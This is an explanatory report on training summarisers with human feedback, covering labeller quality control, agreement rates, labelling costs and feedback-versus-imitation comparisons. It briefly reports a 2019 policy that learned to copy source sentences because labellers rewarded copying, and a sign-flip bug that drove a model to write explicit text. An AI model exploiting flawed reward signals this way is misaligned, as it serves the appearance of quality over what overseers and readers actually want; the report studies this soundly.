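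The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Their written instructions told labellers to mark down summaries that contained information missing from the text, but didn't discourage copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied, labellers chose those summaries because they were accurate, and training made copying more common. On this account, the labellers correctly followed incomplete instructions.

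That does not explain why labellers so strongly preferred both the policy and lead-3 to summaries written by people. Lead-3 beat the human-written references 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/DM. The second explanation is that some labellers used copying as a shortcut for judging summaries. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking a paraphrase, which requires understanding both texts. Labellers could therefore work fast by mainly looking for copied sentences, and the researchers failed to detect or penalise this.

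Evidence from 2020 supports the second explanation for Reddit posts more than for news. The labellers whom Stiennon and colleagues trained much more carefully still preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DM references, scoring them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7 on average, respectively. The researchers suspected an error and checked the judgements. Labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher in 20 of 143 cases, and their preference for the copied sentences was reasonable. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, often because the publisher had written the bullet points for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article.

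On TL;DR, however, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labellers, although the 2019 labellers had preferred it to the references almost every time. The 2020 team had also removed very short and low-quality reference summaries, which may explain part of this large difference but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### Random mistakes and shared habits

The same paper includes two tasks on which the method worked well. Labellers read four continuations of a passage of fiction and chose the most cheerful in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. They preferred continuations from a model trained using only 5,000 of these choices to the pretrained model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training with 20,000 choices gave about the same quality.

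Labellers agreed less often on cheerfulness than on TL;DR summaries, even though the task was simpler. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 46% for summaries, where random choice would give 25%. A labeller and a researcher agreed 44% of the time on cheerfulness, a little more often than two labellers did, but only 38% of the time on TL;DR, less often than two labellers did.

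The paper gives inconsistent figures for agreement between researchers and labellers on TL;DR. The main text gives 46%, compared with about 60% between researchers. A more detailed table in the appendix gives 38%, plus or minus 5, and lists 46% as the agreement between pairs of labellers. The main text probably uses the figure from the wrong row.

If the table is right, the TL;DR labellers shared some standard that the researchers did not. The margin of error is wide, so this is only suggestive, but a common habit of rewarding copied sentences would produce this pattern. It would also explain why noisier labels did less harm on the cheerfulness task. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while the reward model learns a habit that many labellers share.

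A habit that labellers share is also hard to detect by testing the policy on the same people, because they reward the same thing in the test as in training. The researchers called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed many sample summaries so that readers could judge for themselves.

### Quality control during live training

The 2019 project bought its labels from Scale AI, a company that manages freelance labellers. The researchers supplied instructions and about 100 worked examples. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers and collected questions that several of them answered the same way. It then mixed these questions into the work of a larger pool of freelancers as a test, and removed the freelancers who did badly on them.

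This procedure is standard, but it fitted poorly with a policy that was learning at the same time. The test questions used summaries from the original model, which at first looked just like the real work. As the policy changed, its summaries stopped resembling those in the test questions, so a freelancer could in principle tell which questions were tests. Training also had to wait for labels, which put pressure on Scale to return them quickly. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

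Careless labellers are hard to catch because honest ones often disagree. One summary may be accurate but miss the point, while another gets the point but invents a detail. Labellers have to decide which fault is worse, so disagreement between them is not evidence of carelessness. The researchers suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, because two people who would name different problems might still agree that both problems are real.

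An earlier version of the task, with ratings from 1 to 10, was worse. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before comparing them. When most honest scores were 7 or 8, a freelancer could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Labellers also changed their standards as the policy changed the samples they saw.

Labellers had no way to raise an alarm, either. In one run on the cheerfulness task, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever labellers liked least. The instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The text stayed fluent because the same error had also reversed the KL penalty. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.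 They later suggested something like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

### The 2020 protocol

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches between training runs, as the 2019 team had recommended, and dealt with the labellers directly. They began by comparing many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then wrote instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

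The researchers paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison, which presumably weakened the incentive to rush, though labellers still had to meet a minimum speed. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked too slowly or agreed with the researchers too rarely did not continue.

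Before comparing two summaries, a labeller read each one without seeing the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposes ambiguities that a reader who knows the story would miss, such as the apparent break-up in the reference summary of the first-date post. Writing an interpretation also makes it harder to judge summaries just by matching their sentences against the source, although the researchers did not give that as a reason.

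The labeller then read the post and compared the summaries on the nine-point scale. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and matching the post's style. According to the instructions, no fixed rule could determine how to weigh these qualities against each other, and labellers would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

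Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they differed from others. The researchers also occasionally labelled comparisons themselves and checked each labeller's choices against their own. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss difficult cases in a video call. The researchers kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

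The researchers also checked for labeller drift, a gradual change in the standards labellers apply. In most batches, they included comparisons between an imitation model's summaries and the reference summaries. Both kinds of summary stayed the same, so a change in how often labellers preferred one kind would probably mean their standards had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant throughout the project.

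### How much people agreed

The two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable, because random guessing produces 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. A simple correction is

$$\frac{p-c}{1-c},$$

where $p$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from guessing. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Applied to the TL;DR figures, it gives:

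| Who is compared | 2019, four options | Corrected | 2020, two options | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

The comparison is rough, because choosing the best of four is a different task from choosing between two, and the 2020 figures leave out cases in which either person had no preference. But the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between labellers and researchers changed much more.

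The 77% and 73% in the 2020 column come only from comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model. Labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. The researchers also trained labellers to agree with them and kept those who did, which contributed to the labellers' higher figure. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the whole training set.

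Agreement depended on what people were comparing and how proficient they were. It ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers chose between two varied samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient chose between an imitation model's summary and the reference. On the hardest comparisons, researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. This rose to about 95% when they had discussed the cases, so many of the disagreements were not fixed differences of taste.

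Some comparisons have no obvious right answer, though. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is afraid that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her mother-in-law will take offence. She also has trouble organising her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dress and the bridal party, but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The researchers picked this case because it clearly shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage.

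### More votes or more comparisons

Asking several people about the same comparison gives a more reliable answer. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most comparisons, to cover as many as possible.

A simple model shows why this was probably the right choice. Suppose each person picks the truly better summary with probability $a$, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. Setting this to 0.72 gives $a \approx 0.83$. A majority of three is right with probability

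$$a^3+3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.92,$$

and agrees with one equally reliable researcher about 78% of the time. This is very close to the observed 77%, so the model describes these labels fairly well.

Adding two votes to a label and taking the majority raises its accuracy from about 83% to 92% and triples its cost. A label that is right 83% of the time carries about 0.35 bits of information about which summary is better, and the majority vote carries about 0.6. Three single labels on different comparisons carry just over 1 bit in total, and the reward model can train on three pairs of summaries instead of one.

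The same reasoning helps explain why removing doubtful labels did not help. The researchers found that labels marked with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping. Leaving out the labellers with the worst agreement rates did not help either. Under the simple model, a labeller who agrees with researchers only 65% of the time still picks the better summary about 73% of the time, so discarding their answers removes a lot of information along with some noise. Labellers are also more likely to report low confidence when two summaries are close in quality, and a reward model needs some close comparisons in its training data.

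The calculation assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently. If most of them tend to make the same mistake, as the 2019 labellers may have done, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain, and collecting more comparisons does not help. Fixing this requires better instructions and training for the labellers.

Labels used for testing are different, because errors in them can hide real differences between reward models. When choosing among reward models, Stiennon and colleagues filtered the test comparisons by confidence. They set each labeller's threshold at the level where they expected the labeller's choices to match their own 80% of the time.

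### What the labels and training cost

The 64,832 comparisons from 2020 took thousands of labeller hours and a good deal of the researchers' time. Training the larger policy then took about 320 GPU-days.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human label costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on a 2022 project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Those workers were trying to provoke language models into harmful answers, so the estimate is a rough guide to the cost of summary comparisons, and it covers only labellers' pay. At those prices, the 2020 comparisons would cost about $84,000 to $100,000.

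Computing probably cost less than collecting the human judgements. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives a rental price of $1.75 an hour for one common type of GPU, at which 320 GPU-days would cost about $13,400. OpenAI used different hardware at 2020 prices, so this figure only indicates the scale. The gap is much wider for imitation. In the experiments in *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about one GPU-hour. Having people label those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000, based on a 2021 estimate cited in the paper of $0.50 to $1.00 per example.

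The price per label leaves out much of what a project spends. In 2019 OpenAI also paid for quality-control questions and for answers it later discarded, and its researchers noted that in a short project these could easily outnumber the labels used in training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026), the price per label also understates spending in current commercial contracts. A typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a fairly small one costs about $500,000. The first weeks are spent partly on calibration, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The aim is for the data to be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

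A team without a working training pipeline may not be able to tell the vendor what to change until the contract is nearly over. The later batches may then contain responses from models that the team does not trust. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never contributes to a finished model. He also reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though model-generated labels cost far less.

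### Agreement on newer models' summaries

Better summaries could make labelling harder, because labellers have fewer obvious mistakes to notice. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a test in which two of its researchers each judged the same 50 pairs, comparing a summary from a recent model of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a TL;DR reference. They agreed on 60% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard version of the correction for guessing used above, was 0.21, about half the corrected figure for pairs of labellers in 2020. On general requests for help, they agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. With only 50 pairs, the 60% could easily be off by ten points, but the result doesn't suggest that comparing summaries has become easier.

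Agreement is similar or somewhat higher for other kinds of text. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, about as often as the 2020 labellers, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people approached 80% on 300 pairs of answers to general requests.

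The agreement figures for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) look much better, but its workers had an easier task. Three crowd workers ranked six summaries of each text, one by a person and one by each of five current models. The researchers monitored agreement against a threshold of 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The workers preferred the human summary to each model's between 66% and 90% of the time, and people agree more easily when the differences are this clear. Training a reward model often requires comparisons between two summaries from the same policy, which were the hardest kind in 2020.

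Hiring better-qualified people may help. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that, on an established set of summary ratings, experts agreed with one another significantly more than crowd workers did. But experts are expensive, and evaluating even 100 summaries per model can take weeks.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired labellers, whom they trained, checked and dismissed according to how often they agreed with the research team. The reward model is therefore best understood as an approximation of a small group of researchers' idea of a good summary, as the labellers understood it. The researchers didn't ask the Reddit users who wrote the posts whether the summaries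 conveyed what they had meant.

Of the at least 36 labellers whom the paper thanks by name, 21 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 62% of respondents were women. Some 43% described themselves as white and 24% as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and the rest came from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Two thirds were under 40, and about 85% had a university degree. The respondents were probably a more varied group than the research team, but the labellers' job was to apply the researchers' criteria, so their backgrounds may have influenced the judgements less than one might expect from these figures.

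The researchers considered this acceptable for summaries because they thought it was fairly clear what makes a summary good. When people disagree about what a model should do, they wrote, researchers' labels should not be the standard, and members of the affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as labellers. Lambert still lists related questions as open in 2026, including whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether judging text all day changes their preferences.

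Even for summaries, people's overall choices don't show which qualities they value most. The crowd workers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also rated each summary on a five-point scale for separate qualities. They scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but scored summaries by GPT and Claude models 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A labeller who cares most about coherence could reasonably prefer a different summary from one who cares most about the facts.

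Readers also want different things from the same text. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), people chose between ordinary summaries and summaries personalised for the reader. They preferred the personalised version in 79 of 127 comparisons (62%) with the stronger of two models, and in 60 of 129 (47%) with the weaker. The 2020 reward model could not learn such preferences because its only inputs were the post and the summary, which gave it no information about the reader.

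## Does training on comparisons beat imitation as models grow?

In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 tests of their finished models, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the posters' own TL;DRs 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the small policy would win about two thirds of direct comparisons with the larger model. It would also need only about a tenth of the computing per token, since that grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

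The researchers trained imitation models at four sizes, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, but feedback policies at only two, 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The larger feedback policy did even better, with a win rate of about 70%.

Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary includes), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback policies beat the imitation models on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

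Copying, which distorted the 2019 results, doesn't explain this result. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger feedback policy's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the imitation model of that size. The imitation models were at a slight disadvantage because the researchers had trained them at a lower numerical precision and forgot to allow for this in the evaluation. They estimate that correcting the mistake would have helped the imitation models less than making them 20% larger, which is a small effect compared with that of a tenfold difference in size.

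### Correcting for length

The feedback policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues had tried to limit differences in length by using only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and capping the models' summaries at 48, but one summary could still be twice as long as another.

To estimate the effect, they fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices, using the identities of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In effect, this adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

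$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ preferred})}{P(B\text{ preferred})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}.$$

Here $s$ is a fitted quality score for each policy, $\ell$ is the length of its summary, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly labellers favour length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives a length-controlled win rate.

Correcting for length lowered the feedback policies' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters, but the feedback policy stayed ahead of the imitation model at every summary length.

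The length-corrected figure may not be the better one. If a 45-token summary tells the reader more than a 30-token one and both are within the limit, the longer one may be more useful. The corrected figure is closer to measuring how good a policy's summaries are for their length. The regression also assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, but the researchers' results on news articles suggest that it doesn't.

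### News articles without news training

Stiennon and colleagues next had their Reddit-trained models summarise CNN/DM articles without further training. The summaries differed too much in length for direct comparisons, so labellers scored each one out of 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 1.3 billion | 141 | 4.11 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
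| Imitation on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 138 | 4.26 |
| Imitation on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 |
| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Published bullet points | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, imitation on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The larger feedback policy nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Among this policy's own summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.87 points higher, so the researchers expect it would do better with longer summaries. This is a large extrapolation, because the standard deviation of its summary lengths was only 30 characters. Lead-3 still scored higher than everything else.

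The table also gives the 2020 paper's clearest numbers on whether the advantage of feedback grows with model size. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters raised the feedback policy's score by 0.39 points and the imitation model's by only 0.15. The researchers estimated how length affects each model's score, and using those estimates to adjust all scores to a length of 150 characters barely changes the gains (0.38 and 0.16). At that length, the feedback policy's lead grows from about 0.3 points to about 0.5.

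That is some evidence that feedback scales better, but it comes from two model sizes and a single dataset that neither model had trained on. The pretrained models, which saw a few example news summaries in their prompts, gained even more from size (0.49 points), and the larger one overtook the imitation model of the same size. Perhaps the larger imitation model had just become better at writing short Reddit TL;DRs, which aren't what a newspaper reader wants.

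### Summarising whole books

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to 175 billion parameters and to entire novels. Their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cuts each book into chunks, and the model summarises each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups, usually of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

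Each level of summarisation shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At sevenfold compression, 100,000 words become about 14,000, then 2,000, then 300. The same model writes the summaries at every level, and its input includes earlier summaries from that level as context for the story.

The tree makes human feedback practical. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Training followed the 2020 method, except that the labellers also wrote the demonstrations. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they didn't have to read the rest of the book. The model didn't have the rest of the book either, which could lead to errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, summarised this as a marriage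 proposal.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 books published in 2020 that were most popular on the readers' website Goodreads, because the models could not have seen books that recent. Two labellers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's out of 7.

Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters. The improvement was smaller at 6 billion. Summary length probably explains little of the improvement, because labellers judged how well each summary used its length, and the researchers found no significant effect of length on quality. They also used the test books to choose the best sampling temperature for the imitation models, which if anything favoured imitation.

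All the models scored well below human writers on average. Just over 5% of summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter policy scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. Many summaries read more like a list of events than an account of a story.

The paper includes each source's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The imitation model's summary moves from Obama's thoughts about brutal politics to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and then to American policy in the Middle East. It never explains who Laura is. The reinforcement learning summary is much easier to follow and sticks to Obama's presidency. It leaves out his childhood, marriage and time in the Senate, which the human summary covers.

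Automatic scores also rose with model size. On BookSum, an existing dataset of book summaries, the feedback policies trained on whole trees had ROUGE-1 scores of 36.8 at 6 billion parameters and 41.5 at 175 billion. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to imitate BookSum's summaries scored 39.5. ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference summaries, so this comparison probably favours T5.

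More training didn't always help. A 175-billion-parameter policy trained only on the first branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The final policy, trained on more whole-tree data, was noticeably worse than the one before it, with lower-scoring summaries at every level of the tree. Wu and colleagues considered several explanations, including too little tuning and poor summaries reaching the upper levels, but most of these don't explain why more data would make a model worse. They had no good hypothesis and couldn't rule out a bug or chance.

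### How strong was the imitation baseline?

On TL;DR, the imitation models were trained on summaries by anonymous Reddit users, and the test compared their output with summaries by those same users. A perfect imitator of any size would win 50% of such comparisons, and the 13-billion-parameter model already won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model received perfect scores for 20% of its summaries, close to the references' 23%.

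The quality of the posters' summaries doesn't limit feedback policies in the same way, because labellers can reward a summary that is better than anything the posters wrote. Larger feedback policies therefore had plenty of room to improve on this test and larger imitation models had little, so the dataset partly accounts for the difference in how the two methods scale.

The quality of the demonstrations doesn't strictly limit imitation. T5 scored higher on news than the bullet points it had learned from. In the final tests the models always chose the most probable next token, which can reduce the effect of individual writers' mistakes. Better demonstrations would certainly have helped imitation, but the researchers had decided that collecting enough of them would cost too much.

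The book project had better demonstrations, but its reinforcement learning policies had learned from significantly more data than the imitation models. This could even explain why reinforcement learning's advantage was larger at 175 billion parameters, if a bigger model gets more out of the extra labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In a separate experiment on single passages, they matched the number of labels, and reinforcement learning still did better once they had enough demonstrations.

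The 2020 results also don't isolate the effect of policy size, because the reward model was always as large as the policy it trained. The improvement from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters therefore combines the effects of a larger policy and a larger reward model. When OpenAI researchers later kept the reward model fixed, larger policies gained less from optimisation against it.

Even in 2024, the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) noted that the literature had no comprehensive comparison of how the two methods scale.

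### The open reproduction

Huang and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and used GPT-3.5 in place of human judges. Win rates against the reference summaries rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released.

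The reproduction confirms that feedback helps and that larger feedback policies are better. The 80% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 70%, because GPT-3.5 did the judging. The rise with size also looks steeper than it would have if two of the 1-billion-parameter policies hadn't learned to run words together without spaces, which left them with win rates below 20%.

The 1-billion-parameter reward models also predicted the preferences of the judge, GPT-3.5, poorly. They agreed with it on about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while the two larger sizes agreed with it on 73% and 77%. The smallest policies were therefore trained towards preferences that tended to conflict with the judge's.

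Policies trained with PPO beat imitation models at every length relative to the reference, but their win rates rose as their summaries got longer. Huang and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards by their standard deviation made the policies write shorter summaries and win less often. At equal lengths, policies trained with and without rescaling did about equally well. The judge may have favoured length itself or the extra information that fits into a longer summary, and this experiment doesn't show which.

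### Generalisation and lost variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on OpenAI's Reddit posts and comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 did best, PPO came second and imitation last, on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also trained five sizes of OPT, another open model family, and scored them with a reward model. They report the same order for the largest OPT model, which leaves open whether it holds for the smaller ones.

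These results agree with the 2020 finding that feedback improves summaries of news as well as Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that their feedback models generalise much better to new domains. Kirk and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each method's win rate fell between Reddit and news, and the fall was about the same for all three. This evidence suggests that feedback training produces a better summariser, but one that loses about as much as the others when the kind of text changes.

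Best-of-16 and imitation fell by the same amount, which suggests that the main cause was the imitation model that wrote all 16 candidates. The reward model wasn't the main cause, since its accuracy dropped only from 76% on Reddit comparisons to 72% on news, where people also agree less with one another.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation, but their evidence comes from tests of following written instructions rather than summarisation. Even on instructions, the difference was clear only in their hardest test, where each instruction contained several steps that often built on one another.

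The feedback policy's summaries were also less varied. The researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The feedback policy's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the imitation model's, but there was no real difference on a measure based on how often sentences contradicted or implied each other. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. This matters little to a reader who wants one good summary, but it makes best-of-n less useful because there is less variety to choose from.

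Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both variety and quality, although in principle it should restore variety. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summarisers trained with human feedback lose emotional language and become more neutral, and it attributes about 82% of the pressure against emotional words to the KL penalty. The penalty alone seems unlikely to cause this, because it pulls the policy back towards the imitation model and doesn't reward being more neutral than that model. Both findings suggest that the penalty has effects in practice that the formula for the best possible policy doesn't predict.

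### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

At most positions, the fine-tuned models in the open reproduction chose the token to which the pretrained model already gave the highest probability. Huang and colleagues infer that most of the ability to summarise comes from pretraining, which may explain why general-purpose models can now summarise well without any training on a summarisation dataset.

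Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, gave 28 models 1,800 conversations and a one-line instruction to summarise. GPT-5's summaries included 82% of the key facts, and the conversations supported 96% of their statements. Larger models generally did better. Models that reason at length before answering included more key facts but were no more accurate. For example, DeepSeek-R1 included 72% of key facts and was 95.7% accurate, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, included 60% and was 96.2% accurate. Most models were least accurate on casual everyday conversations, which are probably the part of the test most similar to Reddit posts.

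That test included no human summaries, and the tests that include them have mixed results. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated four model summaries and five human ones for each of 48 documents, and the models typically scored higher. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists ranked the human summary first in 52% of their responses. Claude Sonnet ranked second and scored slightly lower than the human summaries on the rubric. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did significantly worse on three of the rubric's categories.

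Human summaries beat models' most clearly in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, where crowd workers preferred them to summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The human summaries were shorter, so length can't explain this result as it partly explains OpenAI's. The five models also judged the summaries, with none scoring its own, and ranked the human ones higher between 70% and 95% of the time. The models' summaries used a narrower vocabulary and followed the order of the source more closely than the human ones.

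The quality of the human summaries probably explains some of the disagreement. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* commissioned new summaries that no model could have seen, and the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. The method of checking facts also matters. People often add true background that isn't in the source, and a check against the source alone counts this as an error. On a dataset of science news, human summaries scored below the models' average under that kind of check, but recovered when claims were checked against outside sources.

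OpenAI cautioned in 2020 that beating the Reddit references didn't mean reaching human level. The largest of these comparisons supports that caution, because much stronger models lost to the human summaries. The newer results reveal very little about how imitation compares with feedback, though, because developers usually train general-purpose models with both. Separating their effects would require training copies of one current pretrained model each way, with the same amount of human work.

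## Is an hour of human work better spent comparing summaries or writing them?

In a side experiment of the 2021 book project, Wu and colleagues found that once the model had learned from about 10,000 demonstrations, labellers improved it more by comparing its summaries than by writing more of their own. Each comparison also took about a third as long as writing a summary.

### The same number of labels

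The experiment left out most of the book tree to save labellers' time. The models, all with 6 billion parameters, summarised only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. A passage was typically about 600 tokens long.

The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, which removes the difference in label quality that complicates the TL;DR results.

Wu and colleagues trained one imitation model on all of their roughly 20,000 demonstrations for these passages, another on half of them and another on a quarter. They then sampled summaries from the last two models and collected about as many comparisons for each model as it had demonstrations. They used these comparisons to train a reward model and run a single round of reinforcement learning. Each of the two resulting policies can be compared with an imitation model trained on about the same total number of labels.

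The policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations, but the policy trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than the model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. So after 5,000 demonstrations it made little difference which kind of label people produced next, but after 10,000, comparisons improved the summaries more.

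The set-up probably didn't favour reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled the imitation models' summaries with moderate randomness, which their labellers had found to work best for imitation models of this size. For part of the project, the reward model was also given a different account of the story so far with each summary in a comparison, although the labeller had usually seen the same account for both. The researchers say reward modelling worked less well on these passages than it had on Reddit posts.

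### Counting the minutes

Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading a passage and writing a summary therefore took about 6.5 minutes, while a comparison would take about 4 minutes if the labeller read the passage just for that comparison, or about 40% less time.

The labellers saved more time by reading each passage once and comparing three summaries of it in all three possible pairs. The reading then adds only 0.8 minutes to each comparison, for an estimated total of 2.3 minutes. The measured time was 1.8 minutes, probably because a labeller who has compared summary A with B and B with C knows all three summaries and often knows how A compares with C.

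If reading takes $R$ minutes, writing $W$ and comparing $C$, and each reading serves $k$ comparisons, then in the time needed for one demonstration a labeller can make

$$\frac{R+W}{R/k+C}$$

comparisons. With the timings above, this is 1.6 when $k=1$ and 2.8 when $k=3$. The measured time gives 3.6.

Labellers could also read a passage once and write several summaries of it. Wu and colleagues briefly tried this, asking for summaries of different lengths, but stopped after the summaries of each passage came out very similar. Comparisons that share a passage also overlap. If labellers made three comparisons per passage throughout, 10,000 comparisons covered only about 3,300 passages, while 10,000 demonstrations covered 10,000.

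These timings give the following totals:

| Labels | Labeller hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 to 730 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 | |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 to 1,470 | Clearly better than the row above |

The lower figure in each range uses the measured time per comparison, and the higher figure uses the estimated time. The better summariser took about a third fewer hours of human work.

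Counting hours also changes the result at the smaller scale, where the two kinds of label seemed equally good. The extra 5,000 comparisons took 150 to 190 hours and improved the model about as much as 5,000 extra demonstrations, which took 540 hours. So once 5,000 demonstrations had been collected, an hour was already better spent on comparisons. No feedback policy was trained from fewer demonstrations than that, so the experiment doesn't show at what point writing summaries becomes the better choice.

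At the larger scale, 300 to 380 hours of comparing beat 1,080 hours of writing. A test with equal hours would have favoured comparing even more, since labellers could have made roughly 28,000 to 36,000 comparisons in 1,080 hours. The advantage doesn't depend on shared reading. If labellers had reread the passage for every comparison, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons would have taken 1,750 hours, still well below 2,170.

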